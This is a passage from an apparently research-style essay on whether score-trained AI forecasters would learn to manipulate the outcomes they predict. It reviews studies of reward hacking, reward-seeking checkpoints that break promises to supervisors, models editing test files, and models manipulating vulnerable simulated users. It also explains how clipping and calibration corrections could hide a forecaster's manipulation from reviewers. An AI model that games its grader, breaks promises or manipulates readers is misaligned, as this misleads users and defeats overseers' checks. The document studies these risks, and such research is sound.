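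Some jumps are real, because a small change in the returns can make a completely different strategy the best one. In the bank example, suppose a score maximizer compares only low forecasts at first, then gradually searches higher. It announces 3.1% until the search reaches about 93%, the first high forecast with a better expected score. It then switches to that forecast, and the true chance of a bank run jumps from about 8% to about 92%. Someone who tested the forecaster with a slightly narrower search would have seen only a forecast that was a little too low.

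### The ceiling on honest forecasting

A good enough programmer can solve every problem, so on coding tasks the reward for honest work can rise until hacking offers no advantage. A forecaster's honest score has a lower ceiling because some events are inherently uncertain. A forecaster near that ceiling has little left to gain from honest work, like a model under a strict limit on correct solutions in Wu and Tang's experiment.

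But in that experiment, hacking always offered the full reward. A forecaster's gain from influencing outcomes depends on how its readers react, and on most questions that gain is zero. If readers react only weakly, influence could be the only way left to improve the forecaster's score and still add too little for training to reinforce.

The effect of capability also depends on the source of the training data. On questions that have already resolved, exaggeration only reduces accuracy, so E is below H for models of every size, and training doesn't favour manipulation even when few honest improvements remain. If developers instead train on outcomes that followed published forecasts, with a learning rule that credits influence, the comparison can change as capability grows. The honest score levels off near its ceiling, while the return from influencing readers keeps rising as the forecaster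 gets better at predicting how they will react.

### Why coding exploits are easier to learn

Coding exploits happen inside the training environment. The model's program runs alongside the tests, and the hack is finished before the training program calculates the reward. Depositors are outside the environment, so their reactions can affect training only if developers later use the outcomes in training.

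Feedback on code also arrives within seconds or minutes. In Wu and Tang's experiment, successful hacking began to dominate after about 6,400 attempts (25 steps of 256 each). A newspaper that published one forecast a day would need more than 17 years to make that many. A service that answered thousands of questions a day could do so in days, but it would still have to wait for the events to resolve.

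A coding model can also make many attempts at the same problem and compare the results. The newspaper can print only one figure for a given bank in a given month, so it has to compare forecasts across different banks, and chance affects every outcome. If an event's probability starts at 60% and moves a fifth of the way toward the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is 63.3%. Telling its score apart from that of an honest 60% at two standard errors would take about 240,000 announcements of each. If the probability moved halfway, the best-scoring forecast would be 100%, and about 420 announcements of each would be enough. In the coding experiment, a successful hack earned 3.5 points, while a program that compiled but failed the tests earned 0.5.

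These differences make it less likely that a forecaster would discover manipulation by trial and error. They matter less if it can work out the strategy by reasoning or has already learned it elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues found that a model can retain a learned exploit after the reward for it is gone. When they switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its answers about exploits remained almost as good. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and its hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Similarly, a forecaster that had learned to influence readers might look honest while it trained on old questions, then return to the strategy when its forecasts were public again.

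Simulated readers, like the modelled users in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, would remove most of the practical obstacles. A forecaster trained on simulated depositors could try sixteen forecasts for the same bank and see the result of each within seconds. Whether the strategy it learned worked on real depositors would depend on how closely the simulation matched them.

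## Do trained models come to pursue their score?

A forecaster that learned to exploit the depositors of one bank might still give honest forecasts about a currency or an election. It needs a general disposition to work out what would score well and report that if it is to approach the score-maximizing forecast on questions unlike those in its training. High scores in training don't establish that it has this disposition because, as Turner argues, a model can earn high reward without ever representing reward.

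*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers models that treat a high score as an end in itself and models that pursue it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. It is specific to a kind of task, so a model could be a reward-seeker when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

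### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that tries to serve its users. Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing the model's beliefs. They train two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For the first copy, half describe a grader that gives higher scores to a compact way of building lists in Python, and the other half describe users who prefer a longer way. For the second copy, they swap the two preferences. Both copies then write code. If the first copy used the compact form in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the model would have followed the grader's preference 50 percentage points more often than the users'.

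In early trials the documents described only one authority, and models tended to assume that the others agreed with it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from its documents that EU law required the compact form. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it adopted the form. Giving the grader and its rival opposite preferences removes this ambiguity. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may recognize that as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

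To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, and note that the original model already leaned toward the grader.

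### Later checkpoints of o3

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from one reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement, and tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

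Averaged over these tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, with an estimated probability of 1.000 in each comparison. Comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. But the increase varied by task, and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader's influence had grown relative to users' was only 17%.

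In another test, this time of honesty, the model needed a tool to finish a programming task but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these roles. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
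|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds, which Højmark and colleagues use for coding style because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. The late checkpoint's honesty depended more on its beliefs about the score than the early checkpoint's did. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

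Reward hacking seems to strengthen the disposition. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. The original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the cheating models had probably learned something broader than how to edit test files.

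### How much rests on one run

This is more direct evidence of a disposition than hack rates are, because it shows what the same model does under two different beliefs about its score. But the experiment varied only the length of training, not model size or the variety of tasks. Højmark and colleagues also note that they studied a single run of a single model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and that the invented documents could have changed the models in unintended ways. Later checkpoints might also have been better at absorbing or recalling the documents, though the researchers examined this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the trend.

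A cruder measure shows little change between the early and late checkpoints. In other tests designed to expose reward-seeking, they reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues argue that written reasoning is an unreliable guide, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3. Its developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards based on automatic checks such as unit tests). The effect did not appear. This could mean that Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, or that the model didn't absorb the content of the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many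 times, so they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

Højmark and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from a second developer, Anthropic, which found that its model Claude Fable 5 represented easily hacked training environments differently from others, and that this distinction sharpened during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Together with the o3 experiment, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but much weaker evidence that it usually does, given the failure on Olmo.

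### How training can spread a trait it never rewarded

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, along with anything else those responses have in common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this as an equation. Let s be how much of some trait a response shows, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the trait is a property of the text alone, its average level changes by

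Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. A second term covers traits whose measurement changes during training, such as a pattern of activity inside the network.

Suppose that in 10% of its attempts a forecaster reasons about how its answer will be scored, and that these attempts do slightly better because the reasoning guards against overconfidence. If a training update makes each such attempt 1.2 times as likely, the covariance is 0.02 and their share of attempts rises from 10% to 12%. The habit grows even though nobody rewarded the forecaster for thinking about its score, and it could also grow if it only accompanied good forecasts without improving them.

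Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from another person, and its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of hints that were right varied between training runs, from 10% to 90%. After training, the researchers gave the model wrong hints and measured how much these changed its answers. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, and the equation closely tracked the change during training.

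The experiment did not vary model size or task diversity, and following hints is a behaviour that differs from a disposition to seek reward. But it does show how readily training can spread a habit that was only correlated with success. A forecaster trained on questions that include expert opinions might similarly learn to copy the experts.

### Why varied training might favour score-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and verifies it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesizes that reward-seeking becomes more likely when training covers more environments, meaning kinds of task that each have their own grader.

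A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes a million attempts during training. In 1% of them it works out what the grader checks and aims for that, and in the rest it relies on tricks that work only in the current environment. Only the practice at reasoning about graders carries over between environments.

| Number of environments | Practice at the tricks for each one | Practice at reasoning about graders |
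|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49,500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| 99 | 10,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| 1,000 | 990 attempts | 10,000 attempts |

A model trained in only a few environments gets ample practice at the tricks specific to each one and has little to gain from reasoning about the grader. When there are many environments, it gets little practice at each one's tricks but a lot at the general strategy of reasoning about the grader. If only 0.1% of attempts had reasoned about the grader, the model would have practised that strategy and each environment's tricks equally at 999 environments instead of 99.

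*Physics of RL* works this out in a fuller model. The expected reward in an environment is

pR + (1 − p)L,

where p is the share of attempts that reason about reward, R is the average reward of those attempts and L is the average reward of the others. Training raises p when R is larger than L, and both R and L improve with practice. Reward-seeking can therefore win because it earns more from the start, or because it improves fast enough to overtake the local tricks. In the simulations, the rarer it was at first, the more environments it needed in order to take over. On logarithmic scales the relationship was close to a straight line.

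The post's author calls some of the mathematical model's assumptions strong and unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly never helps an AI that is also thinking about reward. The simulations contain no language model, so they show what follows from the equations, not what happens in real training. One commenter argued that reward-seeking might depend on the local skills, in which case an AI would do better to develop those. For example, knowing that a grader checks for a fast program is of little use to an AI that can't write one. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments and is not reward-seeking.

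Variety in training favours general strategies of every kind, and forecasting has several good ones that don't involve the grader, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Whether models also learn to think about the grader across many tasks depends on how much doing so adds to those strategies.

### Are larger models coherent enough to pursue a score?

A model that tends to seek a high score may not pursue it consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They divide a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt at a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. In every task and leading model they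 tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed between experiments, so they doubt that scale alone will eliminate incoherence.

This counts against the idea that a large model would flawlessly carry out a long plan to control events. It is weaker evidence about single forecasts, because variance can make up most of the error even when there is a small, persistent bias. Suppose an event starts at 60% and its probability moves a fifth of the way toward the forecast, so the score-maximizing forecast is 63.3%. If a score maximizer's answers vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, variance accounts for 90% of their squared distance from the honest 60%, and the model would look like a hot mess by this measure. If the probability moved two fifths of the way instead, the best forecast would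 be 80%, and the same random variation would account for only 20%.

Averaging many answers also reduces random errors but not bias. Over 1,000 questions like the first one, the variation would shrink to about 0.3 points and the 3.3-point exaggeration would remain. A newspaper that published the average of many runs would therefore remove most of the incoherence and keep the manipulation. But a consistent error need not come from pursuing a goal, since a model that has learned the wrong date for an election would also make the same mistake each time.

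*Utility Engineering* (2025) used a different kind of test and found more consistency in larger models. The researchers collected each model's choices across many scenarios and checked how well a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, could account for them. The fit was better for more capable models, so the result bears directly on scale. But the test measures stated preferences, which may not predict what a model does when it has a task to complete.

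The two results are compatible because a model can choose consistently between outcomes when asked, yet fail to pursue a goal consistently over hundreds of steps. Making a single forecast is more like choosing between outcomes.

Consistent preferences about the world could lead a forecaster to give a forecast that doesn't maximize its score. In the bank example, a score maximizer with full knowledge announces 100%. A forecaster that wanted the bank to survive would announce less than 1%, which would lower the true chance of a run to about 8%. Both forecasters would manipulate the outcome, but only the first supports the claim that forecasters converge on the highest-scoring forecast. If *Utility Engineering* is right that values become more coherent with capability, manipulation driven by preferences about the world deserves at least as much attention as manipulation driven by the score.

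### Manipulating only the people who respond

Reward-seeking experiments with coding style involve no audience, but in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to manipulate those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

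The experiment measured behaviour toward users like those in training, and its main lesson is about where the reward comes from, not the effect of scale. It doesn't show whether the models had a general aim of winning approval or had learned separate habits for separate kinds of user. Nobody appears to have published a replication. Still, it counters the hope that forecasters will learn to be honest because most training questions have no reactive audience and so favour honesty. A model that can tell which questions have a reactive audience can learn to answer those differently.

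For a forecaster, the vulnerable 2% would be questions whose answers depend on the forecast. Suppose the probability of each event starts at 60% and moves 40% of the way toward the figure the forecaster announces. Exaggerating on these questions alone would lower the expected Brier loss on each from 0.240 to 0.232, but would lower the average over all questions by only 0.00016. Nobody could detect that in the forecaster's overall record, even though the exaggerated forecasts would be 12 points too high.

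But Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded their models for the reactions of the users the models had manipulated, and the forecaster would need the same kind of feedback. A forecaster that trains on resolved questions doesn't get it, even if it can tell which audiences would respond.

### When the event is the grader

A coding grader can reward something other than what the user wants, so it can be worth a model's effort to guess what the grader checks. A forecaster's grader applies a proper scoring rule to the event's outcome. On resolved questions, this rewards an accurate probability, which is also what the user wants. A forecaster that already reports its best estimate therefore gains almost nothing by thinking more about the grader, so in the terms of *Physics of RL*, R barely exceeds L. Adding questions about more countries or industries wouldn't change this, because they would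 all have the same grader.

Some reasoning about scoring could still spread, as with the forecaster that guards against overconfidence. This reasoning always leads to an honest report on old questions, but it could lead to a different answer on a question with an audience, because the forecaster might include its own influence on the outcome when working out what would score well.

Real forecasting questions don't always have such a neutral grader. If a question asks whether a government will "significantly" cut spending, a person or an AI model has to decide what counts. A reward-seeker would then forecast the ruling rather than the event, and training would reward it for modelling whoever makes the ruling. Predicting a ruling is very different from causing a bank run, but it gives the forecaster practice at treating its score as separate from the truth.

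Reward-seeking is more likely to come from earlier training. If developers turn a general-purpose language model into a forecaster, the model may keep a tendency to seek reward that it learned on coding tasks. Further training on resolved questions wouldn't remove this tendency, because a reward-seeker and an honest reporter give the same answers to those questions. However, reward-seeking can depend on context, and none of these experiments tested whether it carries over from writing code to estimating probabilities.

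If reward-seeking did carry over, the model's forecasts would depend on how it believed they would be scored. When the newspaper asks about the bank, a model that expects a Brier score on what happens after publication has a reason to announce 100%. If it expects reviewers to check whether it manipulated the depositors, it has a reason to announce 10%, much as the late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If it expects no score at all, reward-seeking gives it no reason to prefer either forecast.

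The o3 experiments also made it easy to act on the grader's preferences, because the documents described them and choosing one kind of quotation mark over another had no downside. A forecaster has to work out for itself how readers would respond, and if it overestimates their response, exaggerating lowers its score. When readers react only weakly, even a perfectly calculated exaggeration hardly improves the score. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly models follow a preference they have learned about, but not whether models would search for such a small gain.

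## What deployed forecasting systems show

Forecasters already in use could have learned to exploit their readers only if their training or selection rewarded it. A commercial AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a scaffold, a program that guides the model through research with prompts and tools. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040. The system divided the research among several subagents, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A scaffold improves the research without changing the model's parameters, so any disposition to manipulate would have to come from the underlying model's training.

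### Training on resolved questions

Other developers do train models to forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used 2,113 training questions and 265 later test questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. All the questions had already resolved. The researchers set a cutoff date for each question 7 to 90 days before it resolved, and kept only those the market gave a probability between 10% and 90% on that date. The model could search the web up to three times, read pages and look up financial data before it submitted a probability. To keep the model from seeing the outcome, the researchers blocked prediction-market sites, removed search results dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check the remaining results for hints of the outcome.

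They trained the model with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that samples several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 minus the Brier loss. If an event had happened, a final forecast of 80% earned 0.96 and one of 60% earned 0.84, so training reinforced the searches and reasoning that led to 80%. Neither attempt could affect the event, which was over before training began.

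On the test questions, the trained model's average Brier loss was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. But a forecaster that always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market price, which Afifi and colleagues hid from the models, scored 0.189. Forecasters can still gain a lot from better evidence on questions like these, so influencing outcomes is far from the only way left to improve.

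*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained a forecaster on questions about past events, because waiting for new events to resolve is too slow. One language model wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. Another discarded faulty questions and removed hints of the answer, leaving about 52,000 questions. The forecaster had to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and give the probability q that it was right. It could read only articles published at least a month before the question resolved. On 302 test questions, a model with 8 billion parameters had a better Brier score after GRPO training than a model with 120 billion. In a separate test with another model, larger training sets kept improving the results.

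Their reward added a point for a correct answer to a version of the Brier score. If an answer has probability π of being right, the model still does best by reporting π as its confidence. It then scores on average π² from the Brier part and π from the added point, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.11 instead of 0.01. The model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time with the Brier part alone and about 4% of the time with both parts.

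The added point doesn't reward influence on old questions, but it would make influence more valuable on live ones. If publishing a candidate's name raised that candidate's chance from 10% to 20%, the expected reward would rise by 0.03 under the Brier part alone and by 0.13 under the combined reward. Developers who moved this reward from old questions to published forecasts would unintentionally strengthen the incentive to manipulate.

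Both groups used a learning rule that can reward a forecast for influencing the outcome, but they trained on outcomes that their models' forecasts could not affect. In that case the honest forecast also scores best, as the comparison of learning rules and data sources showed. Afifi and colleagues build on two earlier recipes, one by Turtel and colleagues and one by Jeen and colleagues, that also relied on resolved questions.

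### Learning from live events

Some newer systems learn from events that happen after their forecasts. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily training cycle. At 20:00 the program collects questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and makes its forecasts, and the program stores them. At 20:30 the next day the program looks up the outcomes, assigns a reward to each stored forecast and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

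The order of events is the same as in on-policy training, but the cycle doesn't show the forecasts to anyone who could act on them. If the operators published the forecasts, the same program would train the model on outcomes that its forecasts had influenced.

Even then, the result would depend on which forecasts the method compared. Suppose the model makes two forecasts for the bank, 9% and 11%, and the newspaper prints one of them. Printing 9% makes a run slightly less likely, which improves the expected score of both forecasts, because the program scores both on the same outcome. Whichever forecast the newspaper prints has an expected score only about 0.0002 higher than the other. If the method subtracts the group's average reward without rescaling it, as Chandak and colleagues do, training gives the model almost no incentive to forecast below the accurate 10%. If the method instead compared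 a 9% forecast for one bank with an 11% forecast for a similar bank, the expected score of the 9% forecast would be 0.0064 higher.

Subtracting the group's average has much the same effect here as subtracting rivals' scores in Hudson's joint scoring. This is a side effect of the method, though, and would disappear if each attempt had its own simulated readers.

Trading agents also get feedback from live events. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that traded on a real Polymarket account. The paper calls large-scale policy training on live markets infeasible because each exploratory trade uses real money and the market takes days to resolve.

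In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events. Each model lost between 16% and 30.8% of its money. The trading did not change the models' parameters, but each model received a summary of its recent wins and losses and could keep notes, so it could learn from live outcomes through its prompt. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market, and Zhang and colleagues judge the positions too small to move prices materially.

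| System | What learns from outcomes | Could its forecasts or trades have changed them? |
|---|---|---|
| Afifi and colleagues | The model's parameters | No, the events were over |
| Chandak and colleagues | The model's parameters | No, the events were over |
| Han and colleagues | The model's parameters | Not unless someone saw the stored forecasts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Notes and summaries in the prompt | Hardly, because the trades were small |

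Larger AI traders probably move prices. Astral Codex Ten reports a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easiest profits. But changing the price of a bet usually doesn't affect the event. Buying shares in a candidate's victory doesn't give the candidate any votes. A trader that pushes the price up before it has finished buying also pays more for the remaining shares. The exceptions are bets on prices themselves, such as how high Bitcoin will go in a given month. None of these accounts describes an AI trader that influenced the event it had bet on.

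### What tournament scores measure

On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters now roughly match the best humans. In the summer 2026 comparison that Wilson reports, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. The professionals did somewhat better individually. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

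*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Alexander cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives similar figures from the ForecastBench benchmark, where the best specialized AI systems score 68.8 and the typical superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) scores 68.9. Harford cautions that the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

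The tournament questions include who will win Nepal's elections and where the Pope will travel. The bots' forecasts don't influence these outcomes, so a bot that reports its honest estimates would score as well as one that tries to maximize its score. The bots' rise to near parity is strong evidence that they have become better at estimating probabilities, but it isn't evidence about whether they would manipulate outcomes they could influence.

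Tournaments also select forecasters on live questions. Metaculus' team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so picking the ten best made a large difference. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, choosing the best scorers from a large population favoured learners that influenced their own data. Tournaments could likewise favour bots that influence outcomes, but only if the bots' forecasts affected how some questions resolved.

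Conditional questions bear on the ability to manipulate because, to find the score-maximizing forecast, a system has to make a conditional forecast of what would happen if it announced each possible figure. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. High tournament scores may therefore overstate how well current systems could predict their own effects. The experts Alexander spoke to expected performance on conditional questions to improve gradually.

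The audience for AI forecasts is growing. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints probabilities from three AI companies next to those of human experts. Astral Codex Ten predicts that businesses will ask AI forecasters how much a new product will earn, and that political consultants will ask how an advertisement would affect a candidate's chances. If a company cancels every product with a poor forecast, the forecast affects the outcome, and nobody finds out whether a cancelled product would have sold.

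### Predictors that already change outcomes

The predictors that most clearly influence outcomes are much simpler than these language models. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) discusses credit scoring and software that police use to predict where crime will be high.

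The policing case shows that a forecast can change how much crime police record without changing how much occurs. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, and police record 30 under normal patrols or 50 under extra patrols. If the software flags one district and police send extra patrols there, they record 50 burglaries in that district and 30 in the other. The forecast looks correct, and a model retrained on those records would flag the same district again.

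King and Mertens base their argument about these cases on how the systems work and don't measure the effects. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) point out in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that researchers on algorithmic fairness have given the ethical problems of such systems little attention.

Even if a forecast measurably causes harm, that does not show that the system chose the forecast for its effects. A mortality model fitted to old records gives a patient a 90% risk of death because similar patients usually died, and it would give the same figure if doctors ignored it. The same is true of the hypothetical radiotherapy model that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe. Harm from such models is not evidence that training pushes predictors toward manipulation, because the models do not compare the effects of different forecasts.

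Such models can be influential without being capable. King and Mertens observe that a prediction has an effect only once somebody treats it as credible, which may happen because the predictor has a good reputation or because a procedure requires a prediction. A crude risk score that automatically triggers a hospital protocol can change more outcomes than the winner of a forecasting tournament. So far, the strongest AI forecasters have mostly answered questions that their forecasts barely affect, while the most influential predictors have been too narrow to model the people who read their predictions. The convergence claim is about systems that are both capable and influential, and there is little experience with those.

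### Why the record looks the same

Suppose a hospital model gives 1,000 patients an 80% risk of death, and 800 of them die. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier loss of 0.16. The record would be the same whether all 800 would have died anyway, or only 400 would have and the forecasts caused the other 400 deaths by leading doctors to withdraw treatment.

The effect of announcing p is f(p) − q₀, where q₀ is the probability of death without a forecast. The outcomes that followed p provide an estimate of f(p), but q₀ can't be estimated because the record has no outcomes for similar patients without a forecast. Adding more patients who received forecasts would only make the estimate of f(p) more precise. If the hospital had withheld the forecast for 100 patients chosen at random, about 80 would have died under the first explanation and about 40 under the second.

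A school experiment avoided this problem by making the predictions at random. As King and Mertens recount, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, who described the experiment in 1968, told teachers that a test had identified pupils who would soon make remarkable intellectual gains. In fact, they had picked about 20% of the pupils at random. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others', though King and Mertens cite later work that warns against overstating the size of the effect. Because the choice was random, the difference can't reflect any skill in spotting promising children. The experiment also shows a prediction helping to make itself true when nothing had optimized it for accuracy.

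Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to catch because they "prompt no error signals" (King and Mertens), so a hospital that investigates only wrong forecasts would miss them.

Withholding forecasts shows whether they influence outcomes, but not why the model produced a particular figure. Suppose the hospital learns that a forecast of 80% doubled the death rate. It still couldn't tell whether the figure came from an honest model or from one that maximized its score and selected 80% over 40%, which would have been equally accurate. The hospital would also need to know how the model's forecast would change if doctors reacted differently.

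A score maximizer that is free to misreport leaves a detectable gap between its forecasts and the outcomes. For example, it announces 100% for the bank, but only 94.6% of such banks fail. A reviewer would probably take that for ordinary overconfidence. Routine adjustments could also hide part of the gap. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecasting agent that limits submitted probabilities to between 2% and 98%, and tests corrections that adjust forecasts to match past outcomes. With such a limit, the newspaper would print 98%, and the chance of a run would still be about 94%. A correction fitted to the published record would bring the printed figure closer to the actual failure rate and make the forecaster look well calibrated, but most of the banks would still fail.

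### How influence gets into old data

Training on resolved questions protects against manipulation only if neither the forecaster nor its earlier versions affected the answers. Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of questions loses value as new base models with more recent knowledge appear, and their method can keep generating questions from recent news. Each new set would cover a period in which more AI forecasts were public and could have affected the answers.

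Suppose the newspaper prints a 90% forecast for the bank on March 10 and the bank fails in April. In June, developers add the question to their training data with a cutoff of March 20. The question passes every date filter because the filters check when information appeared, not what caused the outcome. The new model might also find the newspaper's article in its search results. The blocklist that Afifi and colleagues use covers prediction markets and their copies, but not newspapers that quote an AI forecast.

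The new model learns from an outcome that its predecessor influenced, although each row of the data still contains a question, a cutoff date and an outcome. It may correctly learn that banks tend to fail after a trusted forecaster announces a 90% chance of failure. This training run doesn't reward the model for influence, because its own forecasts can't change the April failure. Over several generations, however, models are repeatedly retrained on outcomes that earlier models influenced, and this process settles at fixed points, including ones where banks fail.

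A small change in procedure would reward influence directly. Developers might save the forecasts they had published and reinforce those that scored well, as Han and colleagues' program does with its unpublished ones. If the method compared forecasts for different events, it would reinforce those that had made their events easier to predict. Training a new model on fresh forecasts for the same old questions looks very similar, and developers might describe both methods as training on historical data, but only the first would reward forecasts that readers had acted on.

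Fybish and Susnjak call the general pattern an outcome feedback loop and warn that its effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. They also describe a related loop in which a model's decisions determine which outcomes enter the data. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so a retrained model is trained only on the loans that its predecessor approved.

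The evidence a forecaster reads can also influence it without any retraining. Murphy's agent and the three leading systems it is compared with all receive the market price in their prompts. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved its forecast toward the market's when given the price. If AI traders help set that price and AI forecasters then copy it, their forecasts will become more alike even when none of them affects the event.

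## Experiments that would test the claim on forecasters

Records of deployed forecasters look much the same whether a system is honest or exploits its readers. Researchers could instead create situations in which an honest reporter and a score maximizer give different answers. In 2025, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* called for research on self-fulfilling forecasts, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment with language-model forecasters of different sizes. The designs below are therefore proposals, although researchers have tried parts of them in published studies.

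### A simulated world with known reactions

The most direct test would train forecasters of many sizes in a simulated world where the researchers set how forecasts affect outcomes. Each question could describe an invented bank in a few sentences, and a program would decide whether a bank run occurred. The researchers would train each size of model with both ordinary gradients and policy gradients, using each method once on outcomes settled in advance and once on outcomes drawn after the model's forecast was public. Testing versions of each model saved at several points in training would separate the effect of longer training from that of a larger model.

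A model that trains on settled outcomes also needs to learn how depositors react. Otherwise, it might fail to exploit them only because it doesn't know how they react. The training data could include announcements by another newspaper that picked its figures at random, along with what happened after each one. The model could then learn f without gaining from an announcement of its own.

The bank-run function from Oesterheld and colleagues suits this experiment because its accurate forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are well separated, and its score-maximizing forecast is 100%. Functions with sudden thresholds are less suitable because Farina and Perdomo show that retraining can reach the score-maximizing forecast at a threshold without any reward for influence. They also note that when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be infeasible to compute. The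 researchers should therefore average over many versions saved late in each run instead of relying on the last one.

Hudson has tried one part of this design with small networks. Hudson trained them to steer a simulated decision maker, then removed the part of the gradient that ran through the decision, which is like switching to historical data. The networks became less manipulative, though a zero-sum contest between two differing predictions from the same network reduced manipulation faster and by more. Repeating the switch with models of every size would show whether larger models stay manipulative for longer once training stops rewarding it.

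### Measuring the captured gain

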